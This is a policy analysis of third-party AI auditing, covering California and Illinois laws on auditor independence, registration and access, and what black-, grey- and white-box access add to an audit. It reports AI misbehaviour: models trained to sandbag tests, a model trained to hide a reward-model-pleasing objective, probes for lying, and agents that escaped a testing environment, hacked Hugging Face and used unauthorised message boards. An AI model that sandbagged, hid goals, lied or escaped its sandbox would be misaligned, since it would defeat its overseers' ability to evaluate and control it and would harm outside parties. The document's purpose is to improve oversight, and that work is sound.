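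The enacted text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, applies the first bar only while the individual is taking part in the audit. An auditor who finishes on 30 June can now apply for a job with the auditee on 1 July, but under the old version could not have joined it until the following summer. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because it forbids seeking or negotiating for a job as well as accepting one. Under the old wording, an auditor could have discussed a job during the audit and accepted it a year later.

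The bar on former employees still lasts 12 months, but now covers only people who had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit. Someone who left the developer last month could join the audit team if they worked in marketing, but not if they helped run its safety testing.

Shorter bars may be justified in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues favour cooling-off periods in both directions, but accept that long ones might exclude too many of the people who understand frontier models. They suggest instead letting recent employees work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors, under a lead auditor with no such ties. California has in effect done the reverse by keeping the bar on relevant former employees, whose knowledge an audit may need, and dropping the one on auditors who hope to be hired next. This change removes a useful protection, because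 the hope of a job can influence an auditor even without any negotiation.

### California's register of auditors

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The 2025 versions of the bill covered only audits that a statute required, but the enacted definition appears to include voluntary audits of this kind too.

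To register, applicants supply their contact details, any certifications they hold, the laws under which they audit, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards they use. The statute requires no examination, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. The rules on independence and competence apply to auditors once they have registered. The agency may investigate reported violations, and may remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation.

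These rules would apply less clearly to the dependent firm. "Reasonable compensation" for an audit does not by itself count as a prohibited interest, but a relationship that supplies 70% of a firm's income might reasonably be expected to impair its independence. The Act lets the agency settle the question by adopting further professional standards on independence, which could include a cap on revenue from one client.

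Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register, but the law deems them to meet its rules on independence, competence and the content of reports if they comply with their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must refer the matter to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. This partly addresses the Board's 2025 warning that the bill could create overlapping regulation. Accountants can lose their licences, so their independence rules may be more effective than those for unlicensed auditors. However, the profession designed its standards for accounting and assurance in general, and the exemption does not specifically require accountants to show expertise in AI.

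The register may be expensive for the size of the market. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the July 2025 version, covering the website, staff and complaint handling. The final law differs enough that the actual cost could be higher or lower. The law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover the whole estimate and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a significant one for a non-profit with 15 staff.

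The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed the bill, saying it would mandate audits before standards or qualified auditors existed. In fact, the bill mandated no audits. The Business Software Alliance objected more persuasively that the field lacked a robust framework for governing auditors' professional conduct, but that is also a reason to create one. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, replied that a register would help companies new to audits find an auditor.

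### Designation under SB 813

SB 813 adds a smaller group of auditors whose expertise the state has assessed. In the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, the Government Operations Agency designates the IVOs, although some summaries still describe a state AI safety commission from an earlier draft. Applicants must set out their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether they employ people with sufficient technical expertise and whether they are free of "operational or management dependence" on the companies they assess.

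That phrase does not mention dependence on a client's fees. However, the agency must also consider whether an IVO ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement, and each IVO must report annually on funding changes that bear on its independence. The agency would therefore have grounds to refuse or suspend the dependent firm. Whether it does so will depend on criteria that are not due until January 2028.

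The legislature also removed a provision that would have given developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the mid-2025 version of the bill gave developers a rebuttable presumption against liability for harm if a designated private body had certified their model. Under the enacted law, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. Developers therefore have less reason to hire an IVO.

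### What an auditor should know

Neither state specifies in detail what a competent AI auditor can do, and there is little consensus for them to draw on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing how AI systems fit together, found that more than half the documents did not specify who the auditor should be. Over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a specific quality-management standard.

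For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, the broader field that includes audits, about turning it into a profession. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of risk management, but did not agree on how much of each. Few individuals have all three, so it makes sense to assess teams, as AB 1405 does. Skills also may not transfer between kinds of system. One interviewee thought methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. Someone who can calculate impact ratios may not know how to test whether a model would evade its developer's controls. *Going pro?* therefore recommends certificates in separate specialisms rather than a single qualification.

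Several organisations, including BABL AI and ForHumanity, already train and certify AI auditors. Nearly all interviewees saw some value in certification, but many thought their own organisation should be the one to provide it. Without a trusted public body, the organisations that sell certificates could define competence to suit themselves. Experienced auditors also have little reason to sit an exam, so a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner.

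An international standard already exists for auditors of AI management systems. Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 governs the bodies that certify them. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which requires them to be impartial and forbids them to sell consultancy on such systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including for the competence of audit teams. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can check whether a certifier meets the standard.

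A legislature could copy this arrangement, in which a public or publicly recognised body vets auditors before they start work. The certificates themselves are a weaker model, because even a well-qualified and impartial certifier can't fix a loose criterion. Interviewees in *Going pro?* complained that ISO/IEC 42001 often requires only that a process exist. One said that a company could comply with some criteria by doing almost nothing or an enormous amount.

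### An oversight board for auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies. It sets standards, inspects audits and can discipline the firms that perform them. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deborah Raji proposed a similar board for AI that would certify auditors, set audit standards and oversee the process. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit version that could keep up with the industry. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the board could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

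Of these measures, inspection has the most direct evidence. Raji and colleagues cite a study which found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those, mostly abroad, that it could not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the theory that inspection improves auditors' work. Inspection changes the incentives even for the dependent firm. The firm might lose 70% of its revenue over a harsh report, but it could lose the right to audit anyone if an inspector found a negligent one.

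A board would have to recruit qualified inspectors from the same few hundred people whom developers, auditors and governments already compete to hire. It would also need to see the evidence behind each audit. California makes this possible by requiring registered auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, although the agency's express power to investigate applies only after someone reports a violation. In Illinois, even the state agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

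As a smaller first step, a state could recheck a sample of audits each year. The New York State Comptroller rechecked hiring audits once and found potential problems that the city had missed. Neither Illinois nor California requires routine rechecks.

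## What auditors need to see and how much access is enough

Even an independent and competent auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows it too little. Auditors generally want more access, while companies resist because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. To decide how much access to require, legislators need to know what each kind adds to an audit's findings.

### Access to the model

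*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about it, and time. The paper is about testing for dangerous capabilities, but the same division suits most AI audits.

With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. For example, an auditor could give a hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. A chatbot's developer can make black-box access more informative, without revealing the model's internals, by letting the auditor read the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters that block harmful requests, or test a version without the training that makes the model refuse them. If a model fails to help with a cyberattack, these additions help the auditor tell whether it is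 unable to help or is refusing.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Access to the probabilities may let the auditor calculate the rate directly.

White-box access covers the full internals of a model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). Auditors can use these to search for inputs that make the model fail, or to train a small detector, called a probe, that looks for signs of lying in the activations. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find abilities it does not normally show. Auditors can do all of this without taking a copy of the model. *Black-Box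 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run such tests indirectly but not copy the weights.

These labels are too loosely defined for a statute. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, but Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to the logs, instructions and tool records available to a business that runs someone else's model. A law that granted "grey-box access" could therefore entitle an auditor to output probabilities under one definition and to usage logs under another, so it would be safer for the law to list the items.

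### Information, staff and unreleased models

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how a company built and uses a system. This includes training data, which can show what a model might have learned and where a bias came from. Auditors of widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

Usage logs show what the system did in practice. This matters because users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out. For an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, the logs can include every command it ran.

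Without internal documents, such as the developer's own test results, an auditor may have to take the developer's word. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors interviews with staff, governance records and information on how the company allocates its computing power. Auditors can learn from interviews whether staff follow a written procedure, and from computing records they might discover a large training run that the company has not mentioned.

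Auditors may also need access to models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a testing environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit limited to released products would not have covered the prototype.

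The outside investigation of that incident was limited in time, scope and access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They had seven agreed questions to answer and could not query the main model involved. They still produced a 91-page analysis of how the agents had worked together, but their terms did not let them investigate the company's safety practices more generally.

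### Time and the three access levels

Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators given one to three weeks can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed. But if the evaluation takes longer, the developer may change the model in the meantime and release a version that the evaluators never saw.

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three levels:

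| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, with filters that the evaluator can switch off | Minimal for the most part, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning | Substantial, such as a detailed description of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

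The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word, and Charnock and colleagues read level 1 as the minimum that would comply. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which falls short of even level 1. Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide level 2. At the start of 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

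### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers have since tested most of the claims in their argument.

They first argue that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are far more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. The paper compares attacks that use only prompts with attacks that alter a model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning generally brought back more suppressed knowledge than the best prompts did, so it gave a more cautious estimate of what an attacker might achieve. Casper co-wrote both papers, so the second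 is not fully independent support for the first.

The number of possible inputs matters much less when the audit concerns an average. An auditor can estimate the selection rates of men and women from a sample of CVs, just as a pollster can estimate support for a candidate without questioning every voter. The claim holds for audits of a system's worst behaviour, but New York's law requires only impact ratios.

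Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access hides a system's components. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request through an ordinary public interface, the auditor cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The developer can solve this by letting the auditor switch the filter off. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and given British and American government evaluators several versions of their safeguards to test.

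A more serious objection is that a developer, or the model itself, may behave differently under test. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an exercise there in which one team trained five models. Some of them deliberately underperformed on certain tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase, it spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying special prompts and using probes on the models' activations. According to a summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, the team was more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging. It put the chance at 25% for one model that was sandbagging, and called that model the only one fit to deploy.

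The exercise supports the objection, since black-box methods had very little success. But the team also had access to activations in that phase and still got the answer badly wrong. Its probes had looked promising until the opposing team added odd habits, such as double negatives, that triggered false positives.

Fine-tuning worked much better. When the team could train the models in the second phase, a single worked example from the relevant test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This supports Casper and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning can expose abilities a model does not show, the best-supported part of their argument. But the same training improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred.

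Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box access is the necessary minimum, because it gives evidence about the actual system, works whatever the internal design, and carries less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues could accept all of this, since a necessary minimum may not be enough. Cen and Alur go too far, though, in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, because the model could deliberately underperform in tests or the developer could tamper with its answers.

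### The hidden-objective exercise

Casper and colleagues also claim that training data and other background information help auditors find problems, and that white-box tools find problems that black-box tools miss. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic that is relevant to both claims. The researchers gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

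Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 odd preferences that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. It also began to exploit the other five, which indicated that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

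| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | API only (black-box) | No | More than 70 |

The result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it first appears, because the third team never used the weights. It prompted the model until it mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and was about to search the training data for those terms when another search turned up the invented documents. The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours and could not rule out simpler explanations, such as that the model had been trained to do each one separately. Access to the training data would have let the team rule out many of those explanations.

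The first team did rely on white-box access. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more readable concepts, and found the answer in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning would have turned up the same documents without any access to the model. But starting from a recipe that inexplicably contained chocolate, the autoencoder could lead to the documents about reward models, while the search found only more recipes.

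The exercise probably overstates the value of training data, because the data included documents that spelled out the secret. Only one in 10,000 of the documents the teams received did so, but the training data behind a real fault may contain none. The teams also differed in size and experience, and the fourth came from outside Anthropic. Marks and colleagues think the fourth team could have succeeded in principle, since the model would describe all 52 preferences to anyone who asked about the fictional Oxford study by name.

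Human teams cannot repeat an exercise like this once they know the answer, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* discusses. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. The agent tried each of 13 sets of tools 16 times on each of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in about 37% of attempts. The best tools, which were black-box and used another AI to generate a wide variety of prompts, raised this to more than 50%.

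White-box tools gave mixed results. In one group of models, one tool raised the auditing agent's success rate at identifying a subtle opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%, but other tools added little. The agent often failed to use good evidence that a tool produced, so a more skilled auditor might benefit more from the same access. The scoring was also lenient, because the agent could submit up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Even so, the results are evidence against any general rule that white-box tools find more problems.

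### How much each resource improves an audit

Most of this research compares one kind of access with another and leaves out how much data and computing power the auditor has. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes for each audit task with every combination of access, data and computing power on a grid, and measured how well each probe did. This let them test whether an auditor could make up for having less of one resource by using more of another.

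| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
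| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Computing power (parameters in the probe) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

A hidden layer is an intermediate stage in a model's calculation, so access to it means access to the activations at that stage.

The outputs already contained most of what the auditor needed to measure fairness gaps. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the hiring example, the tool selected 40% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 0.10, so an error of 0.10 could hide the gap completely.

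Auditors can measure a gap between groups more precisely when they can run more queries. If an auditor tested that tool on 50 men and 50 women, chance alone would typically move the measured gap by about 0.095. With 500 of each, it would move the gap by about 0.03. Seeing the tool's internals would do little to reduce this error.

The other two tasks use AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

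In the task on substituted answers, the developer responds to a query with the model's answer to a similar input that produces the opposite result. For example, when an auditor submits the CV of a woman whom the tool would reject, a dishonest vendor might return a successful man's result. Probes that saw only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although the best combinations did better.

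A vendor willing to fake predictions might also fake activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder, because the faked values would have to be consistent across many layers. The risk would be smaller if the auditor ran the model directly instead of relying on the vendor to report the values.

Lie detection gave a more complicated result:

| Transcripts | Hidden layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
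| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. Once the probe had the layer nearest the output, each further layer added 0.01 or less to its score. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between models. With only the reply text, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, extra data could replace access to hidden layers. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

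A lie detector with a score of 0.98 can still give an auditor many false alarms. It might catch 90% of lies but also flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues trained them on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other lies, such as a model denying that it knew an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models lied by choosing a different answer under similar pressure, two of the probes scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training data often made the results slightly worse, probably because the probes became too specialised. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 may be a better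 guide to practice than 0.98.

### The limits of the simulations

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers each, and learned from artificial data. A real hiring tool might read whole CVs and contain millions of parameters, so the numbers would not carry over even if the general pattern did. The language models were of realistic size, but their lies came from a benchmark. Goyal and colleagues also needed the right answer in every case to train and score their probes, and a real auditor does not have those answers. Their charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so the results are closer to what an auditor could achieve with luck than to what one should expect.

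The grid also stops at activations, so it does not cover fine-tuning, training data, usage logs or internal documents. Fine-tuning mattered most in the sandbagging exercise, and training data in the hidden-objective exercise. The finding that deeper access often brings diminishing returns therefore applies only to hidden layers, and is no reason to refuse an auditor the training data.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes trade one resource for another, which could help negotiations when a company refuses access to its model's internals. Charnock and colleagues say that different aspects of access do not appear to substitute for one another. In their example, black-box tests might miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour) even if the auditor had the full training data. Both views are reasonable for the cases they describe. More queries can replace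 internal access when the auditor is estimating an average, but they did not help detect substituted answers.

### Matching access to the question

A law should therefore decide what the audit has to find out before it decides what the auditor may see. The evidence suggests different priorities for different questions:

| Question | Access that matters most | Access that is not enough or adds little |
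|---|---|---|
| Does a hiring tool select groups at different rates? | Complete applicant records, or a large number of test queries | Weights and activations add little |
| Has a developer followed its own safety framework? | Internal documents, staff interviews and a list of internally used models | Testing the released model is not enough |
| Could a model do something dangerous if someone tampered with it or it were sandbagging? | Fine-tuning, a version without safeguards, and several weeks | Ordinary public access is not enough |
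| Did the company give the auditor genuine answers? | Activations, or the right to run the model directly | Predictions alone are useless |
| Why did a model misbehave? | Usage logs and training data, with white-box tools as a supplement | Conversation with the model is often not enough |

New York's auditors struggled to get basic data on applicants, and a right to inspect model weights would have helped them little. In an Illinois audit, emails and interviews might show whether managers ignored a warning before a release, but weights would not. But if the developer promises in its framework that a model cannot give a certain kind of dangerous help, the auditor may need to fine-tune the model to check.

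The main difficulty with this approach is that an auditor may not know at the outset what access it needs. The fourth team in the hidden-objective exercise could see that the model behaved oddly but had no way to find out why. A law could set a minimum level of access for each question and let the auditor request more when it finds a specific warning sign. For example, if an auditor noticed that a model performed much worse on official tests than in everyday use, it could ask to fine-tune the model.

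Developers might object that this would give auditors an excuse to demand everything. Requiring auditors to justify each request in writing would limit that risk, and someone other than the developer would have to settle disputes. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. An auditor who found no sandbagging after a week of black-box tests would then have to report those limits, and readers could give the finding little weight.

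## Legal rights of access and the protection of confidential information

An auditor who needs a company's internal emails, or a version of its model without safeguards, can get them only if the company agrees or the law compels the company to provide them. The value of a legal right of access depends largely on who decides what the auditor needs, how quickly the company must provide it, and what happens if the company refuses. Companies have good reasons to fear leaks, so laws that grant access also restrict what an auditor may do with the material.

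### How three laws word the right

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | EU AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor may see | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | All relevant data and premises, with answers to questions | Technical documentation and, where relevant, datasets; the model itself only as a last resort |
| Who decides what is needed | Not stated | Not stated | The notified body, which must give reasons if it asks for the model |
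| Deadline | None | No fixed number of days, but help must be timely | None |
| If the company refuses | No separate penalty | The auditor must explain the gap; the company risks a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | The notified body can withhold the certificate |

The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to "all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations", expressly including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require auditors to work on its premises and keep what they learn confidential, and may impose "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". The local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* says that late amendments on protecting proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

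Suppose an auditor in Illinois is checking whether a developer followed its own framework before releasing a model, and asks for the messages in which managers discussed the release. The developer replies that the signed approval form is enough. The auditor can accept the form or refuse to certify the result. It can also note the developer's refusal in its report, which must describe the nature of the information it reviewed. But the auditor can't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. The Act's whistleblower rules appear to protect the developer's own safety staff but not the auditor, so a strict confidentiality agreement might discourage the auditor from telling the attorney general about the refusal.

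The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials is not the audit the Act requires. A developer that fails to have the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the Act's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be $30 million.

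Article 37(2) of the Digital Services Act (DSA) also handles conflicts between confidentiality and the audit better than Illinois does. It requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential, but says this duty must not hinder their work. Illinois has no such qualification. A developer there could ban auditors from taking any notes, and an auditor would have to argue that a right of access implies a right to use the material.

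Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body assessing a high-risk system starts with the technical documentation and can have full access to the training and test data if its task requires it. It may also demand further tests or run its own. It gets access to the model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Offering data before parameters makes sense for many questions, as the hidden-objective exercise suggested. It makes less sense if the auditor suspects sandbagging, since fine-tuning worked in that case. But the company has a strong reason to cooperate, because it can't sell a system that needs a certificate until the notified body issues one.

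Financial auditors have a stronger right. Under sections 499 and 501 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can require a company's staff to provide any information the auditor thinks necessary. Anyone who fails to provide it without delay commits a criminal offence, unless it was not reasonably practicable to provide it in time. The Act settles all three questions in the auditor's favour. AI developers could fairly object that a frontier model is much more dangerous in the wrong hands than a company's accounts.

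The DSA's procedure for academic researchers could deal with that objection. Under Article 40, a platform that receives an approved data request has 15 days to ask the national regulator to amend it. The platform may ask only if it lacks the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information. It must also propose another way to provide access, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. In the Illinois example, the developer would have to explain why letting an auditor read managers' messages on site would endanger its secrets. It would probably lose, and the auditor would have an answer within about a month.

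### Why developers fear leaks

The most serious risk is theft of a model's weights. Anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer could not get the copy back. The developer could sue a careless auditor, but a non-profit with a few dozen staff could pay only a small fraction of the loss.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because people can carry them in their heads. A researcher who learns which of two training methods worked can't forget it and may need only a sentence to pass it on. Developers can argue that such a leak would be dangerous as well as commercially damaging, because it would help less careful competitors catch up.

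The shortage of evaluators increases the risk of confidential information passing between competitors, since the same organisations work with several of them. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside companies. An evaluator who has found an unusual weakness at one company will naturally want to look for it at the next, and just asking about it may reveal something about the first company.

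Some audit evidence is dangerous in itself. For example, a record of successful attempts to get a model to help with a biological weapon could serve as instructions. Auditors may also see private information, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, businesses paste in confidential documents, and auditors of a hiring tool need data on applicants' race and sex. Few of these people expected an outside auditor to read their records, and the company remains responsible to them under privacy law.

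Auditors may also be easier to hack than the companies they audit. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either case, but it regarded both as near misses.

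These are strong reasons to protect the material, but they apply much more to some items than to others. The Illinois auditor in the example wants managers' messages, which create no risk of anyone stealing the weights. A developer should therefore have to justify each restriction for the item it covers. Otherwise, it could cite that risk to withhold records that are merely embarrassing.

### What the safeguards cost an audit

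If auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises, confidential material can stay in the building, but nobody can recheck their findings if they can't keep a record of what they saw. Suppose an auditor reads 400 release records and finds that managers signed 12 of the approvals after the release. Without notes, the auditor can't list the 12 or test the developer's explanation against them. California's registered auditors have to keep their supporting documents. An Illinois developer may forbid its auditor to keep any, and must itself keep the unredacted report but not the auditor's working papers. A locked archive on the premises, open to the auditor and the regulator, would preserve the evidence without removing it from the building.

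Remote access through a secure interface lets auditors examine a model without obtaining its weights. But the developer usually operates the interface and can see every query, so it may learn what the auditors suspect and prepare its defence. Barring the staff who run the interface from sharing queries with the team under audit would reduce this risk.

Developers can also disclose material in stages, with summaries first and originals only if the auditor gives a reason. This exposes little, but it takes time, and a summary written by the developer may not mention the problem. The auditor could instead choose a random sample to read in full. If 40 of 400 release records were faulty, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time, and the auditor would see only 5% of the records.

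Background checks on auditors reduce the risk of letting in a spy or a careless employee. They also reduce the number of available auditors in a field of only a few hundred people, and a developer that does the vetting can exclude its critics. A public body could instead vet each person once for all developers. Assigning separate teams to competing clients would reduce leaks between companies, but METR, with 21 to 50 staff, would have only about five to twelve people for each of the four developers in its pilot.

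Penalties for leaks give auditors a reason to be careful. The AI Act places the staff of notified bodies under a duty of professional secrecy, whereas SB 315 leaves the matter to the developer's confidentiality terms. Penalties may also lead an auditor who is unsure what the duty covers to stay silent about a real danger, or a small organisation to refuse the work if one mistake could bankrupt it. The law could cap the auditor's liability for honest mistakes and state plainly that confidentiality never prevents an auditor from reporting a violation, or a refusal of access, to the regulator.

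### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research had to negotiate access to OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face, because no statute gave them that access. On 29 July 2026 they agreed on seven questions. According to METR, the questions were which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour.

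The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed scope. OpenAI separately hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. An Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so at least some of the excluded questions would be central to a statutory audit.

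OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not query the main model either. If so, OpenAI was not favouring its own staff, but nobody could test what the model would have done in other circumstances. A law could require developers to keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident until the investigation ends.

The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It depended on data that OpenAI extracted. The first set was about 285 agent transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company could use this kind of selection to hide inconvenient evidence. On the team's third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board.

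The team then checked whether this collection was complete. It drew 100 random messages from a copy of the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Auditors without direct access could use the same method if they have a second set of records to compare. Here OpenAI supplied both sets, so the check was good evidence against accidental gaps but weaker evidence against deliberate ones.

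The original plan allowed only two days on site. OpenAI invited METR's team back twice to address gaps in the data, and METR says each return visit substantially deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report. A statutory auditor should not have to depend on the company for an extension.

Nobody could read so many transcripts in six days, so the team used AI agents to analyse them, spending about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found errors in their work and could not rule out that they had lied. An auditor who is not allowed to take data off the premises could easily face the same choice between using the company's own model and leaving most of the evidence unread.

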